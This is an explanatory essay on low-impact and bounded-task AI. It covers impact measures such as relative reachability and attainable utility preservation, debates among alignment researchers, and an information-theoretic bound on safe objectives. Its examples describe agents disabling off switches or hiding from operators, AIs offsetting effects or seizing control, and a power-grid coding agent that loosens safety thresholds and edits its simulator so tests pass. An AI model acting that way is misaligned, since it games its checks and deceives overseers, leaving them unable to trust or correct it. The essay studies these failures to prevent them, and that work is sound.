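Yudkowsky's wording for the cancer cure would leave that judgement to the operators, but the AI would still need an impact measure that flagged the nerve gas to them. For a strawberry in a sealed room, a short list might cover most of what could go wrong: heat, gases, radiation, living material, and messages to the outside. That list contains some information about values, but far less than all of it. For nanomachines loose in the world, the list would be much longer, which makes Kosoy's objection stronger.

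### Thinking about one small box

Bensinger suggests restricting what the AI thinks about, instead of describing every effect it must avoid. For example, it might think only about physical structures smaller than 10 micrometres, or only about a particular five cubic feet of space, which is enough to hold two strawberries and a plate. An AI that never considered anything outside that space would not plan to fortify it or think about the person who could switch the AI off. This approach would not require a general definition of impact or an AI with a detailed model of people.

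Developers would still have to make the AI want to build the right thing inside the box. Bensinger expects this to involve more questions of value than the restriction itself. They would also need a way to control the AI's thoughts, not just its outputs, and he does not know what research would provide one.

Wentworth objects that a system that ignores the outside world can still change it. Optimising one small region very hard causes many side effects elsewhere by default. For example, he expects that a system building nanotechnology inside a one-metre cube would release as much waste heat into its surroundings as a nuclear weapon.

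People can at least set a numerical limit on heat. A box with a 10-kilowatt power supply cannot give off much more than 10 kilowatts for long, unless the system finds another source of energy in its materials. A superintelligent system might well find one, and Wentworth's objection also covers toxic waste and anything else that leaves the box.

Bensinger agrees that the plan would be frightening with a system as intelligent as physics allows. He has in mind a system that meets three conditions:

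1. It is only weakly superhuman. It does a vast amount of thinking at the level of a junior Google engineer, with rare, short bursts at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann and nothing dramatically better.
2. It cares only about thinking about the box.
3. It wants to build the particular machine that its designers have in mind.

If the designers are right to be confident of all three, he thinks the system could plausibly save the world and would be unlikely to destroy it if it failed. They could add a margin of safety by sealing the box, putting it in Antarctica or on the Moon, and watching for toxic waste.

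The restriction on thinking supports the other two conditions. A system that thinks about the wider world might improve itself or build a more intelligent successor, and then nobody could be sure that it was still weak or still aimed to build the same machine. The restriction also makes the waste easier to manage. Poisonous waste from a system that ignores people is dangerous in the way factory waste is, but the system has not designed it to harm anyone or escape detection. Bensinger thinks an AI that cared only about the box but spent time thinking about the world around it would be "vastly scarier".

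Bensinger's reply answers the waste-heat objection fairly well for a weakly superhuman system. But it moves most of the difficulty to the third premise of the small-task reply, since people now have to limit the system's thoughts as well as its task. The restriction may also interfere with the task. Copying a strawberry requires a lot of biology, and a mind that can reason about cells in a box might reason just as well about cells outside it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about skills in *AGI Ruin*, saying that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones. Bensinger has a hunch that the ability to restrict an AI's thoughts would get people at least 80 per cent of the way to saving the world, but he hopes nobody will have to rely on it.

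### Standing by, and wanting something only once

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks the strawberry is a misleading test. In the discussion of Soares's post, he argued that an AI that fills the future with dogs would be far easier to build than one that copies a strawberry and stops. Many people care about dogs, so there is at least one known way to produce an intelligent mind that does. There is no such example for the strawberry task, and Turner thinks even its easiest solution might be much harder than aligning an AI for a pivotal task.

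He suspects that even a well-aligned AI would fail the test. Roughly 155,000 people die every day, and an AI that cared about human life would be reluctant to do nothing while that went on. It might also believe that another AI project was about to destroy the world. Copying a strawberry and then doing nothing would go against its values, so aligning an AI with human values is not enough to pass.

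Turner is probably right about a sovereign, but the task is meant for a genie. A corrigible AI could stop after the strawberries and let its operators decide whether to order it to save lives next. The researcher Max Harms, whom Robert Wiblin interviewed, wants to train AI to accept human control as its only objective, with no moral values. Such an AI would have no reason of its own to save dying people or to refuse an order to kill them, so what it did would depend on who gave the orders.

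Joe Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a broader approach, in which people control both an AI's motivations and its options well enough to use its work. An AI that has no opportunity to rescue anyone does not need to be motivated to refrain from rescuing people. Removing such opportunities is easier with a weak system in a sealed laboratory than with one that can invent its own biotechnology.

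Turner's other objection is about how minds form. He thinks it would be very hard to raise a person whose main aim was to copy one strawberry, even with a deep understanding of human motivation, and he expects training to shape an AI's values in a broadly similar way. Training builds habits that apply whenever the situation calls for them. An agent that learns to solve mazes first picks up simple rules, such as going towards a nearby exit, and later learns to plan routes to exits in general. It then tends to look for more mazes. Likewise, if an AI learned to breed one puppy, the same thinking would start again after the puppy was born and lead it to consider another. It would also realise that it could not breed the next puppy if someone switched it off. Turner finds it hard to believe that designers could train a mind to be that sophisticated and still have it stop after a single task.

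An AI might stop without having "one strawberry" as its deepest goal. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes an agent with five separate scores, for deference to people, keeping its off switch available, truthfulness, low impact and a bounded task. The scores are strictly ranked with the task last, so success at the task can never make up for a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a simple formal model of a machine with an off switch. But the proof starts from an agent that already has these priorities, and Turner doubts that training would produce them.

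Current language models are some evidence against Turner's view. They routinely write one poem when asked and then stop, because they were trained to end an answer. That habit may be shallow, though. The models that Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested kept to their targets for dozens of steps before they began maximizing without limit.

Soares expects habits of this type to fail at the worst moment. He imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games and simulated worlds. The AI learns to pursue goals its operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. The company concludes alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes much more general. Its skills carry over to new situations, but its willingness to be switched off does not.

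He attributes the difference to what training rewards. Many tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, so these lessons reinforce one another. Nothing comparable pulls the AI towards the goals its designers intended, and almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Soares draws heavily on human evolution, which produced people who use contraception even though natural selection favoured reproduction. Kosoy replied that the comparison is imperfect. Natural selection acts on behaviour as a whole, whereas an AI that plans with a model of the world can use that model to test its plans in situations it has never met. She expects alignment to carry over better in such an AI than it did in evolution, but not nearly well enough to solve the problem.

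Soares and Turner both expect "do nothing else" to be very hard to achieve. Soares still wants researchers to work on it because he thinks the first AGI systems should have simple, limited goals. Turner would rather study how minds come to care about things such as dogs. His approach may be more promising for a sovereign, but it abandons the small-task reply, since an AI that wants as many dogs as possible has no task to finish.

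Another suggestion is to replace the strawberry with the coffee test, in which a simple robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee with whatever it finds there. People could easily check whether the robot had changed anything outside the house. But they understand every step of making coffee, and could steer the robot remotely using a camera on it. A robot that passed would be useful, but its success would be weak evidence that people could limit a system to a task they do not know how to do themselves.

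## Painting every car pink without other effects

Suppose people order a task AI to paint every car in the world pink. It could do this quickly with self-copying nanomachines, but they might keep multiplying after every car was pink. A low-impact AI would choose another method, because it tries to avoid large side effects of every kind. Yudkowsky uses the example to ask whether people can tell an AI to change only the paint without first explaining what they care about.

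### Any effect and any bad effect

One approach is to list the effects the AI must avoid, such as injuries, blocked roads and poisoned rivers. The list covers only the effects somebody thought to include, and it becomes less reliable as the AI learns to affect new things. Training the AI to recognise bad effects from examples has a similar weakness. What counts as bad depends on values, so the examples may not settle a case nobody thought of.

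This is why Yudkowsky wanted the AI in the cancer example to limit side effects of any kind. The AI can't damage something people care about without changing something, so an AI that changed very little would protect what people care about without having to know what that is. It would also avoid many changes that nobody minds, which wastes some effort but does no harm. Yudkowsky hopes that "any effect" has a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable number of examples, but nobody has written that core down yet.

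### How a measure of change can go wrong

The simplest impact measure counts how many things an AI affects. But whatever the AI does, its transistors move electrons when they switch, and those electrons very slightly influence everything that a signal from them can ever reach. Every plan therefore gets the same maximum penalty, so the penalty has no effect on which plan the AI chooses. The AI might still behave well throughout training, while its model of the world is crude and each action seems to have only a few effects, and then stop behaving well once it has learned enough physics.

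Designers could instead measure the size of the changes, for example by how far each atom moves. This fails in chaotic systems such as the weather, where tiny differences grow into large ones. If the AI has already changed next year's weather by driving to a paint shop, steering a hurricane into a city may add almost nothing to its measured impact. The designers could count only the effects the AI can foresee, but Yudkowsky worries that such an AI might release poison as long as it didn't know whom the poison would hurt.

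A measure that handled chaos could still reward offsetting, in which the AI cancels the results of its own work. If the AI cured cancer, fewer people would die, so it could reduce its measured impact by killing an equal number in some other way. After painting the cars, it might interfere with people's eyesight so that nobody noticed the colour.

An AI could also take control of the world to keep it from changing. In Yudkowsky's extreme version, the AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to how it would otherwise have been. In a milder version, it quietly builds a weather-control system during its first task so that its later tasks disturb the weather less.

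Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford, noticed another failure that occurs when two AIs share a task and each would take over if the other stopped. Each AI compares painting the cars with doing nothing, finds that the cars would end up pink either way, and counts its own impact as almost zero. Together they repaint every car in the world. A single AI could also count its impact as almost zero if it built a backup of itself to take over.

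### Exempting the effects people want

To prevent offsetting, designers could exempt whatever follows from completing the task. The AI would then not be penalized when owners notice their pink cars or when cured patients live longer. But if it used self-replicating pink nanomachines as paint, their spread would also follow from completing the task and so be exempt. The designers would therefore have to separate acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones, a value-laden distinction they had hoped to avoid by penalizing impact in general.

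Yudkowsky considers a way to separate acceptable side effects from unacceptable ones without using values. Almost any method of painting cars leads people to notice the paint, but very few lead to runaway nanomachines. The AI could therefore exempt only the consequences typical of completing the task. This rule gives the wrong answer for an AI shutting down a nuclear plant, because the operators would want it to release as little radioactivity as possible, even if a typical shutdown releases more.

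Less ambitiously, the operators could list the few further effects they want. For a cancer cure, they might allow patients to feel healthier and a larger population to use more resources. The AI would keep all other effects small, or report them in order of size and let the operators judge. Like the list of dangers for a strawberry in a sealed room, this needs only some knowledge of values, so the small-task reply can work without a completely value-free measure. But the measure must still detect the large effects, or the operators would never hear about them.

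### Comparing worlds with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Their AI maximises

U = u − μR,

where *u* is its score on the task, *R* is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty matters. The task score has an upper limit, so that the AI cannot make up for an enormous impact with an enormous success. The penalty has no limit.

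The baseline is a world in which the AI never switched on. To make that world possible, the designers send the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI must keep the future close to what it would have been if the gas had blocked the signal. The designers also hide the AI in a sealed box, because news that it was running could change the world before it did anything.

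The two futures can't match atom by atom, so the designers choose a huge number of unrelated quantities to compare. Armstrong and Levinstein's examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and closing prices in Shanghai. For each possible combination of values *V*, the AI estimates how probable that combination is if the AI is on and if it is off. The penalty is the largest difference:

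R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|.

These quantities don't have to matter to anyone. The hope is that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein think designers would need millions or billions of such quantities to constrain a superintelligent system.

Comparing probabilities helps with chaotic effects that the AI can't predict. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a close election. It serves apricots instead of biscuits, which changes the voter's mind about the candidates and decides the election. The effect is large, but the probabilities hardly change if the AI couldn't predict which way the apricots would push the vote, whereas they change a lot if it chose the apricots to elect one candidate. A related proposal measures how much evidence an observer would need, many years later, to tell that the AI had ever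 run. By that standard, a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace in any record probably had a very low impact.

The designers have to choose μ. They could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. But many small reductions might have no effect, and the next might move the AI straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. For some tasks there may be no safe setting at all, because anything the AI visibly does could influence economic policy or later AI research. Repainting every car is clearly one of these tasks, because the result is itself an enormous visible change.

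The paper therefore describes ways to allow chosen effects. In one, the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks. If the AI is off, a random draw picks the stock instead. A year later, people announce whether that stock beat all the others. The AI has to make the world where it was on and the stock won resemble the world where it was off and the random pick happened to win. So it can raise the chance of a result that people might have got by luck, but should otherwise change little.

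Another design uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and optimizes only for worlds in which the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so a correct answer has almost no impact. The second AI does the same for the vertical coordinate, and together they hit the asteroid. The design exploits the possibility that two AIs can have a large joint impact even though each calculates its own impact as negligible. It works only if neither can observe that the other is running.

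### What an agent can no longer reach

A ban on all irreversible actions would stop an agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) instead proposes subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward. The agent will then break eggs for an omelette but won't break a vase to cross a room slightly faster, because only the omelette's reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

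Their measure, relative reachability, looks at every possible state of the environment and works out how much harder the agent has made it to reach. If *b* is the baseline state, *c* is the current state and *N* is the number of possible states, the penalty is

(1/N) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0),

where the sum runs over all states *s*. In the simplest version, *R*(*x*, *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *s* in any number of steps and 0 if it cannot. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.

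For example, suppose a room is full of vases that a robot can break but not mend. While they are all whole, the robot can reach every combination of whole and broken vases. Breaking one puts half of the combinations out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for the first vase, so the robot has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability has a milder form of the same weakness. The tenth vase adds only about 0.001 to the penalty in this simple version, so a robot that has broken ten has little reason to spare the others.

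The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tested several combinations of the two in gridworlds, tiny simulated environments where an agent moves from square to square. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the best behaviour, and 0 meant the bad behaviour the environment was designed to reveal.

In the first environment, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person while the agent walked to a goal. When the baseline was the starting state, the person eating the sushi counted as a change, so the agent with the relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt to prevent that change and scored 0. An agent without any penalty scored 0.8.

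In another environment, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. The researchers used an inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, and in that state the vase was broken. The agent with discounted relative reachability rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, again scoring 0.

A stepwise baseline prevented both failures. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. Relative reachability with this baseline also scored close to 1 in a third environment, where the quickest route to the goal required pushing a box irretrievably into a corner, while the agent without a penalty scored 0.

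But doing nothing is not always safe. On a winding road, a car crashes if its driver does nothing, so an AI driver would get no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that some offsetting is desirable too. An agent that leaves the house to go shopping should close the door behind it so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. A stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door and doesn't remove the penalty if it closes the door. The designers have to tell the agent which changes were the purpose of the task if they want to encourage it to close the door but not to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

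### Keeping other goals within reach

Alex Turner, who later criticised the strawberry task, developed a measure called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real task. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them. For an action *a* in a state *s*, the penalty is

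Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|,

where *Q*ᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect from auxiliary goal *i* if it took that action and then did its best at the goal, and "no-op" means doing nothing. The agent divides this sum by the total of its *Q*-values for doing nothing, multiplies the result by a number λ, and subtracts it from its task reward. λ plays the same role as μ in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula.

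In this example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Walking through the vase earns a reward of 1, and going around it earns 0.9 because the robot arrives later. The robot has three auxiliary goals, and λ is 0.67. Each route counts as a single action to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Do nothing | Through the vase | Around the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q for keeping the vase whole | 10 | 0 | 10 |
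| Q for standing at the window | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Q for staying near the charger | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of changes | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Sum divided by 24 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Task reward | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Final score | 0 | 0.665 | 0.844 |

The robot goes around the vase. If λ were below 0.24, the robot would walk through it, and if λ were above 10.8, the robot would stay where it was. The result also depends on the auxiliary goals. Without the goal about the vase, both routes would change the other two *Q*-values equally, and the robot would take the shortcut.

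Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated goals can work too, so designers may not need to use their own values to single out things like the vase. A random goal assigns an arbitrary reward to each state of the environment, so destroying something usually affects many of these goals at once. The main experiments used 30 random goals, but five were enough to prevent side effects in the simple gridworlds.

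AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off could achieve more of almost any goal by hiding from them. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage this, but AUP penalises it heavily. This gives the agent some of the corrigibility that the strawberry task requires, but Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also make it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

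Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a worker. The full version of AUP passed all five. An ordinary agent passed two, and relative reachability passed three, failing on the switch and the vase. That version of relative reachability used an inaction baseline and penalised only losses, and the researchers expect it would have passed all five with AUP's design choices. A simpler AUP agent that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch, because disabling it seemed to change very little within one step.

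### More complicated worlds

Gridworlds of this size have dozens of possible states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and earns points for building patterns in blue squares or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns nearby do not affect its score, but the researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked if the agent had never acted.

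Agents without a safety penalty learned their tasks but often wrecked the green patterns. The researchers also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. Some levels contained "spawners", which keep producing new cells at random, and agents with this penalty destroyed the spawners to stop the grid from changing. Larger penalties made agents so inactive that they never finished.

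In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife and needed only one auxiliary goal. They first trained a neural network on 100,000 steps of random play to compress each view of the grid into a single number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number high. They did not tell the agent that green cells mattered. They compared the AUP agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty, training both for at least 5 million steps.

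| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to the ordinary agent | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28 per cent | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75 per cent | about the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63 per cent | lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39 per cent | 11 per cent higher |

These are good results for a method given no information about the green cells, especially near the spawners, where an agent with the simple penalty usually earned no points. On two of the tasks without spawners, however, the simple penalty prevented more side effects than AUP did, though the agent earned fewer points. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the damage still occurred with AUP. That might be tolerable for a cleaning robot, but people couldn't rely on AUP to contain self-replicating nanomachines. The AUP agent worked well with a maximum λ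 of 0.1, became more cautious at 0.5, and stopped moving at higher settings.

### Objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubts that a better formula can solve the problem. He thinks an impact measure should be objective (independent of human values), safe enough to rule out every catastrophe, and still let an AI do useful things. Any two of these requirements are easy to combine. A measure that forbids all action is objective and safe, while a penalty of zero is objective and lets the AI do anything useful. A measure based on a complete account of human values could make an AI safe and useful, but it wouldn't be objective. Shah expects a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two requirements.

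Shah's argument uses AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. People could have valued human superiority at games above almost everything else, in which case AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. An objective measure gives the same result whatever people value, so it must either permit the catastrophe in that world or forbid a harmless program in ours. The measure only has to work for the values people actually have, so the example does not prove the three requirements incompatible, and Shah does not say that it does. But it shows that an objective measure can be safe only if what people care about happens to coincide with what the measure counts as a large effect.

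Lindner and colleagues give an example in which they don't coincide. An AI that runs a chemical plant is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of oxygen. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because the AI shuts the plant if the penalty is high and still favours the toxic reaction if it is lower. AUP could use auxiliary goals that reflect how much people dislike each chemical, but somebody would have to choose those goals well.

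Turner replied that AUP is somewhat sensitive to values, even though its formula doesn't mention them. If people would switch off an AI for doing something they disliked, doing it would change what the AI could achieve, so AUP would penalise it. Shah answered that the more AUP depends on this effect, the less objective it is. Turner had warned against basing an impact measure on an AI's ability to learn values, since that ability may fail. The effect also depends on people noticing what the AI does while they can still switch it off.

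In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna largely agreed with Shah that a value-agnostic measure probably can't be useful in the way researchers want. The interviewer had compared an AI that changes the weather by moving around with one that deliberately sends a hurricane into a major city. It is hard to explain why only the second should count as a side effect without saying that people care more about it.

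A reply under the question *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* argues that splitting a hard problem in two helps only if people can solve one part without the other. The writer doubts that solving impact separately makes alignment easier. They think an AI that already understood human values would probably use some notion of impact, much as a polite person tries not to startle birds on the pavement.

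Turner hoped only to use AUP to build safe technical oracles that would help people solve specific alignment problems. He also expected that even with a perfect measure, somebody would eventually allow too much impact. His proposal gives up some usefulness, which is a reasonable response to Shah's trade-off, but it rules out changing every car in the world.

### Learning the boundary from people

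Christiano would give up objectivity instead. In the comments on Yudkowsky's article *Low impact*, he again relies on an AI that predicts human judgements, this time to avoid any change people would call problematic. Nobody would then have to list the forbidden changes or define impact.

Christiano argues this should work at least as well as a separate impact measure. Suppose the AI can't learn which changes are important but can learn which are big, and 1 per cent of big changes are important. It can then treat every big change as having a 1 per cent chance of being important, and avoid it or ask about it. Any better understanding of people would improve its predictions. He also thinks machine learning has a better record than handwritten definitions, and that low impact is unlikely to have a clean definition.

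Yudkowsky answers that people can't check everything such an AI would flag. He imagines ten checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, which makes 440 checks a day for the whole group. If the AI ranks the catastrophic change 1,000th on its list of worrying changes, nobody checks it that day. Yudkowsky expects long lists because an AI that doesn't understand human values well will raise many false alarms.

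He also distrusts a boundary that nobody understands. A neural network can mistake a carefully chosen pattern of static for a familiar object. A learned notion of "problematic" might fail in the same way when the AI gains new abilities, particularly if its planning searches for actions that seem harmless. If researchers understood what low impact was, they could check whether the AI had learned the right thing. Christiano agrees it is worth studying what measure an AI might learn and how well that measure would work for a smarter system with cleverer plans.

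Christiano's argument is strong for ordinary tasks, where people can supply many examples and correct mistakes. It is weaker for a superintelligent system that invents methods nobody has seen, because the examples give little guidance about those methods. But Yudkowsky's alternative requires low impact to have a simple core, and attempts to find one have not succeeded. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review that treats low impact as the "do nothing else" half of a task, still describes a formal definition as elusive.

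### Side effects in language-model agents

By 2026 much of the work on side effects had moved to agents built on language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the problem in these agents by testing them, whereas earlier work built penalties into training. Some tools block hard-to-reverse actions from outside the agent.

This research seldom tries to define side effects without referring to values. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents on office work, counts a change as a side effect if the user did not authorise it. That definition works well for files and calendars, where it is usually clear from a request what the agent may change. In the tests, the risk of unauthorised changes was highest when the request was ambiguous. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps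 the form of AUP's penalty but replaces its auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers.

An experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) shows that a penalty can have unwanted effects even when its designers know which harm they want to prevent. Agents working for different teams could do each other favours, some of which would damage an absent team's work. A penalty for such damage cut the harm rate among these risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Automatic feedback on what an earlier change had broken helped agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do them.

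AUP also protects only one agent's options, as *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) points out in a research agenda for groups of AI agents. The agenda calls for theorists to identify cases in which no design can separate the effects people want to forbid from the service they need. Shutting down the whole group would satisfy any limit on risk but provide no service.

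## Running a power grid's software on a fixed objective

One way to measure a task's value footprint is to count the bits of information about human preferences that an AI's objective must contain. In March 2026, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy proved a lower limit on the number of bits a highly capable AI needs to be safe. One of their examples is a job that sounds bounded.

A coding agent maintains the software that runs a power grid. Its objective rewards few outages and code that passes tests in a simulator. Some outages are protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, and outages fall. It also edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. It now earns a high reward while the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

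The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them. The three researchers accept that people can usually patch an objective against any particular failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### Two rewards and two reference levels

In the model, an outcome is everything the agent goes on to observe, such as requests from users, incoming data and logs of how the code runs. The true reward *r*\* gives each outcome the score that people would give it if they had time to work out their preferences. The proxy reward *r̂* gives each outcome the score that the designers wrote down or trained. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning that an outcome gets the same score however the agent brought it about.

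The agent knows how its environment will respond to every possible policy, or plan of action, and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. *V̂* is the true reward that people can expect as a result. The researchers compare it with two reference levels:

- The contemporary level, *V*₀, is the expected true reward of the best policy that anyone could choose without specific information about people's preferences or the environment. For the grid, that policy might be to leave the software alone.
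- The primordial level, *V̄*, is the expected true reward from an equally capable agent whose objective contains no information about people's preferences.

The researchers expect *V̄* to be far below *V*₀. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, and a capable agent with an unrelated goal would rearrange it. The safety threshold *V*† lies between the two.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

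The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent would succeed if it tried to bring about exactly that outcome, averaged over the environments the designers think possible. This probability is tiny for an outcome as detailed as a particular year of grid logs, because the logs also depend on the weather and on how much electricity customers use.

The first theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that what people value is independent of what is attainable. If the agent is safe, so that *V̂* ≥ *V*†, then

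I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the mutual information between the two rewards, which is the number of bits that the proxy contains about the true reward. On the right, *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward at the primordial level. *D* measures how far the safety threshold is from the reference level *V̄* + σ̄/2:

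D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The objective must contain at least the amount of information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes needed for a contingency plan. A simplified case shows where the multiplication comes from. In this case, every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0.

1. Each outcome receives a random lottery number between 1 and *L*, where *L* = 1/*p*.
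2. The environment draws one number, and the agent can attain only the outcomes that have it.
3. The agent picks whichever of these has the highest proxy reward.
4. The designers have to write the proxy before the draw. For the agent to be safe, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first for a large enough share of the *L* numbers.
5. Safe outcomes are rare, so this requires an average of at least *D* bits for each number.
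6. The outcomes with one number reveal nothing about those with another, so the total is at least *L* × *D* bits.

Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, the threshold is 0.5 and attainability is one in a million. Then *D* = 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.3 bits, so the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits.

| Attainability | Reference level | Bits per lottery number | Minimum total |
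|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.3 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 2,300 bits |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.3 million bits |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 13.9 | 13.9 million bits |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 13.9 | 13.9 billion bits |

Attainability matters much more than the rarity of safe outcomes. But 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than the text of a typical novel, so these figures do not put a safe objective out of reach. For the coding agent, the researchers suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure is probably too high, because the theorem concerns the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one completely. If one outcome in 1,000 were safe, about 10 bits would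 be enough.

### Goldilocks' Law

The same researchers proved a more hopeful result about weaker agents. Such an agent starts from the best uninformed policies, all equally likely, and multiplies the probability of each by e^(λf), where *f* is the policy's expected proxy reward. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is zero, the agent ignores the proxy. As λ grows, the agent approaches a maximiser, which always takes the policy with the highest proxy reward.

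Their theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that for any limit on the number of bits, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a λ above zero for which the expected true reward is higher than *V*₀. The only condition is that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. To prove this, the researchers build a proxy from a faint copy of the true reward and a lot of random noise. A slight increase in λ favours policies with high proxy scores. The noise has no effect on average, so the result is a small shift towards policies with higher true reward.

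To see how the benefit can disappear, suppose there are a million equally likely ways to change the grid's software. Half of them do little, with a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.7. All but one of the rest improve maintenance, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.8. The last one loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0.

| λ | Chance of sabotage | Expected true reward |
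|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.03 per cent | 0.799 |
| 10 | 4.2 per cent | 0.766 |
| 15 | 87 per cent | 0.106 |
| 20 | 99.9 per cent | 0.001 |

At λ = 10, the average is still better than at the start, even though the agent would sabotage the grid about once in 24 attempts. Goldilocks' Law concerns averages, so an agent can satisfy it and still be too dangerous to use.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot locate the point of collapse in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. In the example, that point depends on the proxy reward for a trick the designers have not thought of. If sabotage earned 3 instead of 2, its probability would already be 99.9 per cent at λ = 10.

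Developers limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version or by stopping training early. A quantilizer also stays close to a baseline of ordinary behaviour. The March researchers acknowledge that all such limits reduce what an AI can achieve.

### What a bounded task changes

The first theorem treats the value of each outcome as a separate fact, so learning that one log is safe reveals nothing about an almost identical log. In bounded tasks, the values of similar outcomes are usually related. For example, if the task is to keep the grid's frequency close to 50 hertz, one short rule covers a vast number of acceptable logs.

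A second theorem allows for some of this by sorting outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula is the same, except that *p* is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. The researchers argue that this hardly helps the coding agent. They consider an environment without randomness, in which the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then no easier to attain than any single outcome in it.

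They describe this assumption as extreme, and it fails for the frequency task. Weather and customer demand determine which exact logs are possible on a given day, but a competent operator can nearly always produce an acceptable one. The cell's attainability is close to 1, so the minimum falls to about 2.3 bits, as in the first row of the table of bounds. The second theorem is therefore compatible with the small-task reply, as long as the acceptable outcomes form a few large groups that the agent can reliably reach.

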